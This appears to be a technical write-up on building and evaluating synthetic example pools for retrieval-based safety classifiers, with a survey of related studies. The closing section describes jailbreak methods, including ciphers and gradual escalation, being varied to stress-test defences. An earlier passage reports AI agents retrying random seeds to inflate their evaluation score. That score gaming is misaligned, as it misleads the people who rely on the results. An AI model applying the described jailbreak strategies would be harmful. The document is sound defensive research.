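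The audit also helps to explain why four automatic detectors caught an average of only 13.5% of the generated trolling, compared with 24% and 29% on two collections of human-written trolling. The generated comments were probably just hard to detect, since people recognised most of the sampled ones as harmful. Without the audit, the low detection rate could also have meant that many of the comments were harmless.

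Auditors should follow the same written policy as the people who labelled the human pool. If the audit finds a systematic error, such as news reports about drugs labelled as drug sales, someone should fix the generation prompt and rewrite the affected batch. For this reason, each entry's record should also include the model, prompt and starting text used to generate it.

### Checking diversity

A pool can look varied when someone reads a few entries and still repeat itself as a whole. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured this in texts produced by steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes:

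h ← h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is a direction associated with a concept such as toxicity, and λ sets how strongly h is shifted along v. One way to find v is to subtract the average state for texts without the concept from the average state for texts with it.

Stronger steering made the concept clearer but the texts less coherent and less varied. The loss was greatest across the whole set. Deshpande and colleagues measured the set's diversity by compressing all the texts together with a standard program, since repetitive text shrinks more. By this measure, diversity fell as steering increased in seven of eight combinations of model and concept.

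They then replaced all the violating texts in a detector's training data with synthetic ones and tested the detector on test texts from the original datasets. The table gives AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random violating text above a random compliant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Concept | Original violating texts | Texts from ordinary prompting | Best steered texts |
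|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness to a source | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | Below 0.836 |

The original texts worked best for all four concepts, although the gap for hallucination was tiny. Steering beat prompting for three concepts at its best settings, but those settings were chosen after the results were known. It beat prompting in only 29 of the 112 main runs.

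To predict which settings would work, Deshpande and colleagues combined success s, coherence c and diversity d in a harmonic mean, after putting all three on a common scale:

3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

One low value pulls this mean down sharply. If s and c are 0.9 but d is 0.1, the harmonic mean is about 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.63. The combined score correlated positively with detection for every concept, whereas success alone correlated negatively overall. But the combined score's correlations were moderate at best, at no more than 0.49 in the main experiment, and coherence alone predicted performance better for unfaithfulness, with a correlation of 0.60. The study supports checking diversity, but doesn't show that the most diverse pool will work best.

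Giving the generator different personas can increase variety. In the trolling experiment, personas raised the number of different words Llama 3.1 70B used in its comments from 4,044 to 6,776. The average distance between comments was also similar to that in human-written trolling collections.

No single measure of diversity is reliable. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o for abusive comments without personas, it often refused, and the output contained only 152 different words. Yet its type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number, was 0.367, while the output generated with personas scored 0.056. The ratio tends to be high when there is very little text. It is safer to compare the synthetic pool with a human pool of the same size, using several measures and text of similar length. Counting clusters of near-copies is especially useful for a retrieval pool.

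### Checking realism

One way to test how realistic synthetic texts are is to train a classifier to tell them from real ones. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, which studies how an author could show that a company had trained a model on their work. The method needed synthetic texts that closely resembled the author's own.

They trained one classifier that used only word counts and another based on a small neural network, then tested both on unseen texts. The scores are AUC (also called AUROC), given as percentages.

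| How the synthetic text was made | Word counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrased real texts | 76.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4 completed real texts | 79.2% | 99.2% |
| A model trained to prefer natural text | 50.2% | 58.9% |
| A model fine-tuned on the author's texts completed short passages | 50.0% | 52.2% |

GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", but the neural network clearly relied on other signs too. The fine-tuned model's output came closest to real text, though its task was easier because it continued real openings and each passage was at most 64 tokens long. Fine-tuning a generator on unsafe texts would also require a collection of real unsafe texts, which the team often lacks.

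A score slightly above 50% is no cause for concern. Random groups of one author's real blog posts gave scores between 52.0% and 58.6%, partly because each post had its own subject. A team can get a similar baseline by splitting its human pool in two and running the same test.

A high score shows that the texts differ in some detectable way, but the difference may have nothing to do with safety. A paraphrased threat that contains "moreover" can still be a good example of a threat. A low score doesn't guarantee useful examples either, because the test doesn't use the safety labels. Exact copies of real texts with randomly assigned labels would score about 50% but make a very poor pool.

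Detectable differences between synthetic and real texts matter most when only one label has synthetic texts, so the test should compare synthetic unsafe texts with real unsafe ones, and safe with safe. Comparing synthetic unsafe texts with real safe ones would mix realism with harm, as the discriminator's prompt did in *Fence*. If real unsafe texts are too scarce for the test, the model that wrote the synthetic ones can also paraphrase some of the safe texts without making them harmful, so that its style appears under both labels. Ahmed and colleagues' generator can write such harmless variants, but they describe all the safe examples as real in their version without real violations.

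### Covering the boundary between safe and unsafe

A generator asked for safe texts often produces obvious ones, such as requests for recipes, which do little to help a classifier judge a crime novelist's question about poisons. Each group of unsafe texts therefore needs safe counterparts on the same subject. For a policy against stalking, an invented pair might be "How can I find out where my ex lives?" and "How can I stop my ex finding out where I live?" Most of the words are the same, but the second person is trying to stay safe.

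*SingGuard* generates such contrasting texts from the same policy keywords as its harmful ones, but Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping generated "benign" queries far enough from the boundary to avoid unreliable labels. Both aims are reasonable, so people should check the closest pairs first.

To find gaps, the experimenter can measure the distance from each unsafe entry to its nearest safe one. A large distance means the retriever will have no close safe example when someone asks an innocent question on that subject. Real safe queries that the classifier wrongly flags on a development set are another good source of missing cases.

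### Testing the pool in a prompt

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from training classifiers, although Sharma and colleagues also tried a prompt with 32 synthetic examples as a baseline. A single wrong label can do more damage in retrieval than in training. Low diversity could matter less if the few texts that cover a subject are good, or more if near-copies crowd out other examples. Filters that improve training data may therefore affect a retrieval pool differently.

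An experimenter can test how much each check helps by building four versions of the pool from the same batch of generated texts. The first would contain the raw output, and the second only texts that passed the label check. The third would also leave out near-copies, and the fourth would replace some obvious safe texts with safe texts that closely resemble the unsafe ones. All four should have the same size and label balance, and the classifier should run on the same human-labelled development set each time. The experimenter should report false negatives and false positives separately, because the closely matched safe texts could reduce wrong flags while letting more unsafe texts through.

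## Measuring how much of the human pool's gain synthetic examples recover

A development set can show which version of a synthetic pool works best, but not how close that version comes to a matched human pool. To measure this, the experimenter runs the classifier on the test set with no examples, with the synthetic pool G and with the matched human pool H. If S(∅), S(G) and S(H) are the three scores, the share of the gain recovered is

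R = (S(G) − S(∅)) / (S(H) − S(∅))

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of unsafe texts with no examples, 86% with synthetic examples and 90% with human ones. The synthetic examples add 6 points and the human ones add 10, so R is 6/10, or 60%.

| Value of R | Meaning, if the human pool helps |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | The classifier does worse with synthetic examples than with none |
| 0 | Synthetic examples make no difference to the score |
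| Between 0 and 1 | Synthetic examples give part of the human pool's gain |
| 1 | The two pools do equally well |
| Above 1 | The synthetic pool does better than the human one |

These interpretations of R hold only when the human pool improves the score. If human examples lower the score by two points and synthetic ones lower it by one, R is 50% even though neither pool helped. The three scores should therefore always appear next to R.

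Medical researchers use the same ratio when they divide a new drug's benefit over a placebo by the standard drug's benefit. Hsieh and Lu (2020) call this fraction retention in *The generalized inference on the ratio of mean differences*. It is useful when the new drug is safer or easier to take, because such a drug can be worth having even if it works slightly less well.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measures the "performance gap recovered" by a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Recovery percentages for example pools use different reference points, so they are not comparable with these values.

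### Keeping everything else the same

A fair comparison needs human and synthetic pools of equal size and label balance, and the same test set, model, policy prompt, retriever and number of examples per prompt. Equal size is the easiest condition to break, because generating 50,000 synthetic examples may cost less than having people label 500. A comparison at equal cost is also useful, but it measures something different and should have its own figure.

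The no-example baseline needs as much care as the pools, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of R. Some models give unusable answers when no examples show them the format. If this lowered the invented baseline from 80% to 60%, R would rise from 60% to 26/30, or 87%, with no change in either pool. Stating the answer format clearly in the policy prompt should remove most of this problem.

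The experimenter should finalize the synthetic pool, like the human one, before scoring the test set. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents check their score for performance gap recovered without limit, and some agents kept trying random seeds to find ones that scored well. A person who generates 20 synthetic pools and reports the best test score makes the same mistake.

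### Separating the texts from the labels

A synthetic pool usually differs from a human one in both texts and labels. The experimenter can build four pools to find out which difference causes a shortfall. The table gives invented AUPRC scores for them, with a no-example baseline of 0.60.

| Texts | Labels from people | Labels from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.80 (R = 100%) | 0.77 (R = 85%) |
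| Written by a model | 0.74 (R = 70%) | 0.68 (R = 40%) |

Switching to synthetic texts while keeping human labels lowers R by 30 points, and switching to model labels while keeping human texts lowers it by 15. Making both changes lowers it by 60 points, more than the sum of 45, possibly because the model labels its own texts less accurately than human ones. This could happen, for instance, if it makes the same mistake about a rule when it writes and when it labels. In this example, a team could raise R from 40% to 70% by having people relabel the synthetic texts, without collecting new ones.

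People should label the human and synthetic texts in one mixed batch, without knowing who wrote each text or which label the generator intended. The labelling model should use the same prompt for both kinds of text. Human texts have no generator-intended labels, so a pool that uses those labels is a fifth condition.

Relabelling can unbalance a pool. If a pool starts with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts and people relabel 100 of the unsafe texts as safe, it then has 1,100 safe texts and 900 unsafe ones. Retrieving a fixed number of examples with each label keeps the proportions in the prompt the same.

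### A worked example from Class-RAG

Class-RAG (Chen and colleagues at Meta, late 2024) has the figures needed to calculate R. Its classifier was a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model that is now old, so the results are more useful for showing the method than for predicting what current models would do.

The pool that did not match the test data came from CoPro, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts for image generators. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) made it with the language model Mixtral 8x7B. The model first listed harmful concepts, such as "murder". For each concept it wrote unsafe captions of up to 20 words that had to contain the concept word, then rewrote each caption to remove the harm. Each caption's label came from the instruction used to generate it. Chen and colleagues sorted the captions for each concept into clusters and stored the most central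 caption from each cluster, which gave 7,050 examples.

They then added 1,691 examples from the validation parts of two other collections, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion (UD), and tested the classifier on the remaining parts. For each test set, the table gives AUPRC averaged over the original and eight versions disguised with changes such as typos or extra spaces.

| Test set | No examples | CoPro examples | CoPro and matched examples | R |
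|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P++ | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.677 | −0.18 |
| UD | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.974 | −0.43 |

For I2P++, R is (0.235 − 0.303)/(0.677 − 0.303) = −0.068/0.374. For UD, it is −0.018/0.042. On both test sets, the classifier did worse with the off-the-shelf synthetic pool than with no examples. One table in the paper lists the I2P++ average with matched examples as 0.912, but the nine scores above it average 0.677, which is also the figure in the paper's text.

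R was even lower on the undisguised texts alone, at −0.36 on I2P++ and −1.62 on UD. The UD figure looks extreme mainly because matched examples added only 0.026 to a score that was already 0.959. The CoPro examples lowered that score by 0.042.

R would be positive with a different baseline. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on CoPro without retrieved examples, using a prompt that listed categories of unsafe content. This model averaged 0.141 on I2P++ and 0.803 on UD. With those scores as S(∅), R would be +0.18 on I2P++ and +0.65 on UD. The negative values are closer to the definition because they compare the same weights with and without examples, while the positive values also reflect differences in training and in the rest of the prompt.

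But the negative figures have a problem too, because Chen and colleagues trained the classifier on prompts that each contained four examples. Removing the examples to measure the baseline gave the classifier an unfamiliar kind of prompt, which probably lowered its score. With a higher baseline, R would have been even more negative.

The training may also have led the classifier to rely too heavily on its examples. During training, the retrieved examples came from the same collection as the texts to classify, so they were usually close matches. The classifier reached an AUPRC of 1.000 on CoPro's undisguised test texts. On I2P++, which was much harder, it reached 0.235 with CoPro examples. That is not far above the 0.16 or so that random scoring would give, since the 4,703 unsafe prompts in I2P++ make up about 16% of the collection.

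CoPro wasn't designed to imitate I2P++ or UD, so these results don't show how a synthetic pool built for those tests would perform. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that machine-written data may differ from the inputs a deployed system receives, and they recommend adding data that resemble those inputs.

The matched examples are also not a true matched human pool. Chen and colleagues added them to the CoPro library instead of testing them alone, so the two pools differ in size as well as content. People wrote most of the matched texts, but nobody judged the I2P++ texts one by one for this test. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) built the unsafe part, *I2P*, by searching Lexica, a website of AI-generated images, for certain keywords and collecting the prompts behind the top results. The safe part consists of captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and Chen and colleagues assumed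 every caption was safe.

Many of the supposedly unsafe prompts may be harmless. When Liu and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through an image generator, automatic detectors judged only 36.5% of the pictures inappropriate. Matched examples may therefore have helped the classifier partly by showing it how to tell Lexica prompts from photo captions. That would inflate the matched gain and bring R closer to zero without changing its sign.

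UD has a different mix. According to *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), it includes 500 sentences from the message board 4chan, 404 prompts from Lexica and 30 built from a template. If all 934 count as unsafe, they make up about 65% of the collection, and even random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.65. This partly explains why the UD scores are high and leave little room for examples to improve them.

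### Library size and wrong labels

Chen and colleagues also tested adding smaller sets of matched examples to the CoPro library. The last column keeps the same CoPro score and changes only the matched score in the denominator.

| Matched examples added | Average AUPRC, I2P++ | Average AUPRC, UD | R on I2P++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 | – |
| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 | −0.34 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 | −0.27 |
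| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 | −0.25 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 | −0.18 |

The first 212 examples produced 60% of the total improvement on I2P++ and 75% on UD. But the last doubling of the pool still added 0.100 on I2P++, so the matched score had not levelled off. R depends on the pool size at which the experimenter stops, so a value of R is hard to interpret without the pool sizes.

The experimenter can also use the curve to report the result as the number of human examples that give the same score as the synthetic pool. If 2,000 synthetic texts do as well as 150 human ones, a team can directly compare the cost of each set.

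The number of examples in the prompt had a similar effect. With matched examples in the library, the I2P++ average rose from 0.303 with no examples in the prompt to 0.632 with two, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. The first two examples produced most of the gain, so changing the number of examples between two runs could easily hide a difference between the pools.

To test how closely the classifier followed the labels on its examples, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the CoPro library and removed the written explanations that normally accompany the examples. The verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" on 99.5% of CoPro's safe test texts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. With a classifier like this, wrongly labelling a safe example "unsafe" is likely to do much more damage than the opposite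 error.

CoPro appears to contain such errors. One sample prompt in the Class-RAG paper includes "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery" as an unsafe example. A nearly identical sentence appears as a safe one. Nothing in the sentence labelled unsafe is harmful, and "scalpel" was probably the concept word that Mixtral had to include.

The explanation didn't correct the mistake. Llama 3 70B was given the label and had to justify it, and it wrote that describing surgery might glorify self-harm. Another example has an error message instead of an explanation. It is unclear how common these faults are or how much they contributed to the negative values of R. Testing the CoPro texts with human labels, as in the four-pool design, would help answer that.

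### How uncertain the share is

The invented result of 60% is much less precise than it looks. If the test set has 500 unsafe texts, the classifier catches 400 with no examples, 430 with the synthetic pool and 450 with the human pool. Adding examples usually also makes a classifier miss some texts it caught before, and the net gains of 30 and 50 don't show these losses.

| Pool | Newly caught | Newly missed | Net gain |
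|---|---|---|---|
| Matched human | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Synthetic | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose also that 45 of the newly caught texts and 10 of the newly missed ones are the same for both pools. A paired bootstrap uses these overlaps to estimate how much R would vary with a different sample of test texts:

1. Record the verdict on each text under all three conditions.
2. Draw 500 texts at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
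3. Calculate all three recall figures and R on this same draw.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of R.

The range here is about 28% to 91%. Using the same draw for every condition makes the estimate more precise because a hard text tends to be hard with any pool. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) also uses the same draw for every condition. If each condition had used a different 500 texts, the range would be about 18% to 100%. Halving the width of the range requires roughly four times as many unsafe texts.

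For AUPRC, the experimenter draws safe and unsafe texts separately, to keep their proportions fixed, and recalculates the whole score on each draw. If the test set contains near-copies, it is better to draw whole clusters of them, because ten copies of one jailbreak provide little more information than one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates a bootstrap interval for the difference between two conditions, but R users have to write a short script.

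R becomes unstable when the human gain is small. Suppose the classifier catches 430 texts with no examples, 436 with the synthetic pool and 440 with the human one. R is still 60%. But if the human gain of ten comes from 30 texts newly caught and 20 newly missed, its standard error is about seven texts. In around 8% of draws the human pool would do worse than no examples, making R's denominator negative. In other draws the human gain might be only one text, so a synthetic gain of six would give an R of 600%.

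Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method that avoids dividing by an uncertain number. Let x be the human gain, y the synthetic gain, and r a possible value of the true share. If r is correct, y − rx should be close to zero, so the method calculates

T(r) = (y − rx) / √(σ²_y − 2rσ_xy + r²σ²_x)

where σ_x and σ_y are the standard errors of the two gains and σ_xy is their covariance. With a large sample, the 95% confidence interval contains every r for which T(r) is between −1.96 and 1.96. In the 500-text example with a human gain of 50, T is 3.2 for r = 0, 0.7 for r = 0.5 and −2.4 for r = 1. So the synthetic examples clearly helped and clearly fell short of the human ones, but the data can't show whether they recovered at least half of the gain.

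If the human gain isn't clearly different from zero, this method correctly gives an interval with no upper or lower limit, because the data don't limit the ratio. An ordinary bootstrap always gives finite limits, so in such cases the true confidence level of its intervals can be far lower than stated. Franz explains that reporting R only when its interval is finite can cause the same problem.

A team can reduce the risk by choosing a test on which human examples help substantially. Wen and colleagues chose their weak and strong models partly for this reason. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* warns that intervals for a similar ratio in medicine are wide unless the main effect is more than four standard errors. In the invented example with a human gain of 50 texts, the interval is wide even though the gain is about 5.4 standard errors.

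It often makes more sense to test whether the synthetic pool is worse than the human pool by more than an acceptable amount. *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (2026) does this for cheaper replacements of recommendation systems. It runs a paired bootstrap on the difference between two systems and accepts the replacement if the loss at the fifth percentile is smaller than the largest acceptable loss. In the invented example, the synthetic pool is four points behind the human pool, and the loss at the fifth percentile is about 6.7 points, so the synthetic pool would pass with a tolerance of seven points but not five.

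This test needs a safeguard, because two useless pools would also score about the same. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* requires both the standard drug and the new drug to beat the placebo, and the standard drug to do so by more than the acceptable loss. Similarly, both example pools should beat the no-example baseline, and the human pool should do so by more than the acceptable loss. The team should choose the acceptable loss before seeing the results.

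All these calculations account only for variation from the choice of test texts. Another batch of examples from the same generator might do better or worse, so the experimenter should generate at least three synthetic pools and report the result for each. The recommendation study requires its decision to hold for all three random seeds, and the same rule would work here. If the classifier's answers vary from run to run, averaging several runs also reduces noise, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found for language-model tests in general.

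Generating more texts does not remove a generator's systematic errors, so a larger synthetic pool may repeat the same gaps. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, warn that treating synthetic data as real observations can bias results and make them look more certain than they are.

### Comparing errors at the same false positive rate

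Examples can raise recall by making the classifier flag more texts of every kind. In the invented table below, the first two result columns use the classifier's written verdicts. For the last column, the experimenter sets the threshold separately in each condition so that the classifier flags 5% of safe texts.

| Condition | Recall, written verdicts | False positive rate, written verdicts | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
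|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Synthetic pool | 92% | 14% | 84% |
| Matched human pool | 90% | 5% | 90% |

With written verdicts, R is 12/10, or 120%, so the synthetic pool appears to beat the human one, but at the same false positive rate R is only 40%. Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures performance at a setting an operator might choose, while AUPRC includes many thresholds an operator would never use.

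The experimenter should set the threshold using safe development texts, not the test set. With 1,000 such texts, a 5% false positive rate means 50 false alarms, and sampling error could put the true rate more than a percentage point above or below 5%. A 0.1% rate would depend on a single text, so very low rates need many thousands of safe texts. The experimenter should also report each threshold's false positive rate on the test set, since it will rarely be exactly 5%.

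If a model returns only a one-word verdict, the experimenter has to report both error rates for all three conditions, because R for recall alone would be misleading if the false positive rates differ. The experimenter could instead ask for a verdict several times and use the share of "unsafe" answers as a rough score, provided that the answers vary.

Results for each policy category are also worth reporting, because an overall R of 60% could include a category in which synthetic examples make classification worse. But R would be almost meaningless for a category with only 20 or 30 unsafe texts. Below a few hundred texts, even ordinary confidence intervals based on the normal distribution become unreliable, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). For small categories, it is clearer to give the number of texts caught under each condition and the numbers newly caught and newly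 missed.

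## What experiments have found about synthetic and human examples

In experiments that compared equal numbers of human and synthetic examples, classifiers have usually done slightly better with the human ones. Most of these experiments were not about safety, though, and few kept everything else the same.

### Equal numbers in the same prompt

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-controlled comparisons. It covers small language models tested on texts in 11 languages, including English, German, Telugu and Welsh. The models sorted texts by sentiment, by topic or by what a user wanted from a voice assistant, and in English they also had to recognise sarcasm.

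Pecher and colleagues had Llama 3 70B generate 200 synthetic texts for each label and filter out unacceptable ones, such as texts in the wrong language. They then filled the prompts with randomly chosen examples, either synthetic texts or human texts from each dataset's training set. They repeated every run 20 times with different random choices.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the classifier, human examples gave about 4 points more accuracy in low- and medium-resource languages, which have less text for models to learn from. In English and German, the difference was about 2 points.

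These gaps are small compared with what the examples added. With synthetic examples, the 8B model beat the 70B generator working without examples by about 15 points in low-resource languages and 9 in high-resource ones. With human examples, it would have beaten the generator by roughly 19 and 11. If the 8B model without examples was no better than the generator, synthetic examples provided at least 15/19 (79%) of the gain from human examples in low-resource languages and at least 9/11 (82%) in high-resource ones.

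Each prompt used to generate the synthetic pool contained ten human examples from the same source as the test texts. Pecher and colleagues say that ten human examples used directly help less than the synthetic texts a model generates from them. But those ten still gave the generator information about the texts' length, how people wrote them and what each label meant in practice. A team with no human examples might face a larger gap between synthetic and human data.

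Human data had a bigger advantage in fine-tuning. Classifiers trained on human and synthetic texts performed equally well up to about 100 examples, but beyond that, only more human data improved the results. With all 400 examples, the gap reached 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and 5 in high-resource ones. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the synthetic texts, which they generated without doing anything to encourage variety.

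Of the four tasks, detecting sarcasm is the closest to judging harassment, because both depend on tone. With human examples, all three small models beat the generator, by up to 30 points of macro-F1. With synthetic examples, two of them beat it by 5 to 25 points, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. Results varied by as much as 20 points depending on which examples were in the prompt, so either kind of example could easily have come out ahead in a single run.

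Retrieval might widen the gap, since the human training data probably contain closer neighbours for many test texts.

### Models that write their own examples

Earlier experiments had no stored synthetic pool. The classifying model wrote new examples for each input and then used them in its own prompt.

In *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with a test text and a label and asked it for another text with that label. GPT-J wrote eight examples this way for each input. On two film-review sentiment tasks, these eight examples worked better than up to five real ones. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated that a generated example was worth about 0.6 of a real one (roughly 5/8).

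That exchange rate reflects both whether the examples were real or generated and how closely they resembled the test text. The model wrote the generated examples to resemble the test text, while the real ones were chosen at random. When GPT-J generated examples from the label alone, their average cosine similarity to the test text fell from 0.31 to 0.07, and they helped less. The generated examples might have looked less valuable if they had been compared with real ones chosen for their similarity to the test text.

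In *Self-ICL* (2023), Chen, Wu and colleagues had the model supply the labels too. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote three questions based on the test question, answered them, and used the questions and answers as examples. The table shows its average accuracy on 23 difficult tasks, most of which test reasoning.

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Three generated examples | 53.9% |
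| Three generated examples with step-by-step reasoning | 55.5% |
| Three real examples | 55.5% |

Generated examples matched real ones only when the generated examples included reasoning and the real ones did not. When neither included reasoning, generated examples raised average accuracy by 3.12 points, or 67% of the 4.68-point gain from real ones. Results varied widely between tasks. On one task about humorous misspellings of names, accuracy was 54% with no examples, 66% with generated ones and 84% with real ones.

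Chen, Wu and colleagues also worried about examples that were too similar to the input. A model tends to copy the label of a very similar example, so a wrong label can do more harm there than on a less similar one. To reduce this risk, they asked InstructGPT for "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions.

The difference between synthetic and human examples nearly disappeared with stronger models. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, tested GPT-4 on exam questions from more than 50 subjects. It answered 82.0% correctly with no examples, 86.1% with examples it had written for each question and 86.6% with human examples. Its own examples therefore gave 89% of the improvement that human examples gave, but the human examples were the same for every question. Weaker models did worse with their own examples than with human ones.

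On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 77.0% with generated examples and 77.4% with human ones, both with written reasoning. But on about 22% of the problems, it succeeded with only one kind of example. A safety classifier could likewise catch the same number of attacks with either of two example pools but miss different ones.

These findings may not apply to moderation. A capable model can solve a mathematics problem, but it needs a platform's policy to determine whether jokes about violence are allowed there. Even when the model writes good example texts, it may label them incorrectly.

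### Sixty-four synthetic examples against four real ones

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, wanted to use private texts to generate synthetic text without revealing the originals. Their method prompts the small model Gemma 1.1 2B with a batch of real texts, combines its next-word predictions and limits how much any one text can affect the result. At the strict privacy setting ε = 1, adding or removing one text changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance for exceptions.

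An older model, GPT-3 babbage-002, then sorted news stories into four topics. The synthetic examples below come from that strict setting.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy with real examples | Accuracy with synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| 64 | 84.7% | 78.7% |

The share of points recovered with synthetic examples depends on how many real examples they are compared with. A set of 64 synthetic examples recovered 53.9 points, which is 90% of the 59.9 points from 64 real examples but 107% of the 50.5 points from four real examples.

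A "bound" therefore has to specify the number of examples. Let S(P, n) be the score with n examples from pool P in the prompt, where P is either H (human) or G (synthetic). The claim that human examples are at least as good as synthetic ones can mean S(G, n) ≤ S(H, n) for each n. The result S(G, 64) > S(H, 4) does not contradict that claim, because it compares different numbers of examples. But it does contradict a claim that a score with human examples limits what any number of synthetic examples can achieve. Since generating more texts is usually cheap, a team could exceed such a limit by adding synthetic examples.

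Amin and colleagues call four real examples "a rough upper bound" for methods that can generate only four. With four of each, the synthetic examples did 0.6 points better than the real ones, but this is far less than the variation of three points or more between random selections.

Using many synthetic examples did not always give better results than using a few real ones. On a task of identifying the film genre mentioned in a request, four real examples gave a score of 56.0%, while 64 private synthetic ones gave 51.6%. Increasing the number of real examples to 64 raised the score only to 56.4%, so adding more examples helped little on this task.

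### Both kinds of example in a moderation prompt

Even in 2026, few safety studies put both kinds of example into prompts. The Class-RAG results allow the calculation, but they gave negative shares for a synthetic pool not designed for the test data. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) provides a more relevant comparison, although this was not its main purpose.

The researchers used Chinese posts from social platforms and a public dataset, which people had sorted into five harmful categories and a harmless one. One method, based on Class-RAG, retrieved similar labelled posts from the training data. In the other, an auxiliary model wrote reference cases for each new post, and the main model compared the post with them. The figures without examples are for Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model underlying both methods.

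| Category | F1, no examples | F1, retrieved human cases | F1, model-written cases | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 54.9 | 74.9 | 66.8 | 60% |
| Pornography | 81.9 | 83.7 | 87.0 | 283% |
| Violence | 70.0 | 91.0 | 77.7 | 37% |
| Bias | 60.1 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 95% |
| Gambling | 84.3 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 132% |
| Harmless | 48.8 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 81% |
| Reported average | 64.3 | 75.5 | 72.9 | 77% |

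The 283% figure for pornography is high mainly because human cases added only 1.8 points. In the two categories where human cases helped most, model-written cases recovered 60% and 37% of the gain. Rules about political content vary by platform and country, so a model may have trouble inventing good cases for them. The reason violence had the largest shortfall is less clear.

If Wu, Lu and Mou fine-tuned their version of Class-RAG, some of the 2.6-point average gap comes from training and not from the examples. They list it among methods that train the model further, and Meta's original design includes fine-tuning. The workflow with model-written cases had no such training. The number of cases may also have differed, since Class-RAG retrieved 32 and it is unclear how many the auxiliary model wrote.

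The human labels can produce higher scores than either prompt method reached. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same small model on the labelled posts gave an average F1 of 84.2, and CARO, the method that Wu, Lu and Mou propose, reached 89.2. CARO trains the model on reasoning that compares each post with retrieved cases. The trained model then writes its own comparison cases and needs no retrieval. A much larger model, DeepSeek V3, scored 80.3 with no examples.

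The idea that a matched human pool sets a ceiling for example-based safety classification has had little direct testing. Wu, Lu and Mou expected stored human cases to be a limitation because a fixed collection may contain nothing suitable for a new post, which is almost the opposite of treating the human pool as an upper bound. Safety researchers do sometimes use the word "ceiling", but for other things. Řeháček and colleagues, for instance, use it for the agreement between their two oncologists.

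### Variants of a newly observed attack

A team that has just discovered an attack may have only one or two real examples of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether machine-written variants could make up for this shortage in *Rapid Response* (2024). They used six jailbreak methods, including hiding a request in a cipher and leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. For each method, Llama 3.1 70B read an observed jailbreak, summarised its strategy and tried to apply it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts in all.

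They compared five defences that used the observed attacks and their variants:

- The fine-tuned guard was Llama Guard 2, an 8B safety classifier, trained on the attacks and an equal number of ordinary requests.
- The few-shot guard was the same classifier without further training. For each new request, it retrieved the five most similar attacks or variants into its prompt.
- A set of text patterns blocked any request that matched one of them.
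- A simple statistical classifier judged each request from its embedding.
- A short reminder about safety, added to the request, encouraged the chatbot to refuse attacks.

Peng and colleagues measured how often an attack got past the defence and drew a harmful answer from the chatbot. They tested new attacks of the kinds already seen, as well as altered versions, such as one that used Morse code instead of another cipher.

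After one observed example of each attack method, the fine-tuned guard reduced the success rate the most, by 99.6% on familiar kinds of attack and by 93.6% on altered ones. The few-shot guard reduced both rates by less, but it lost much less of its effect on altered attacks than the text patterns or the embedding classifier did. Retrieved examples therefore seem to help a language model recognise an attack's general strategy, not just its wording.

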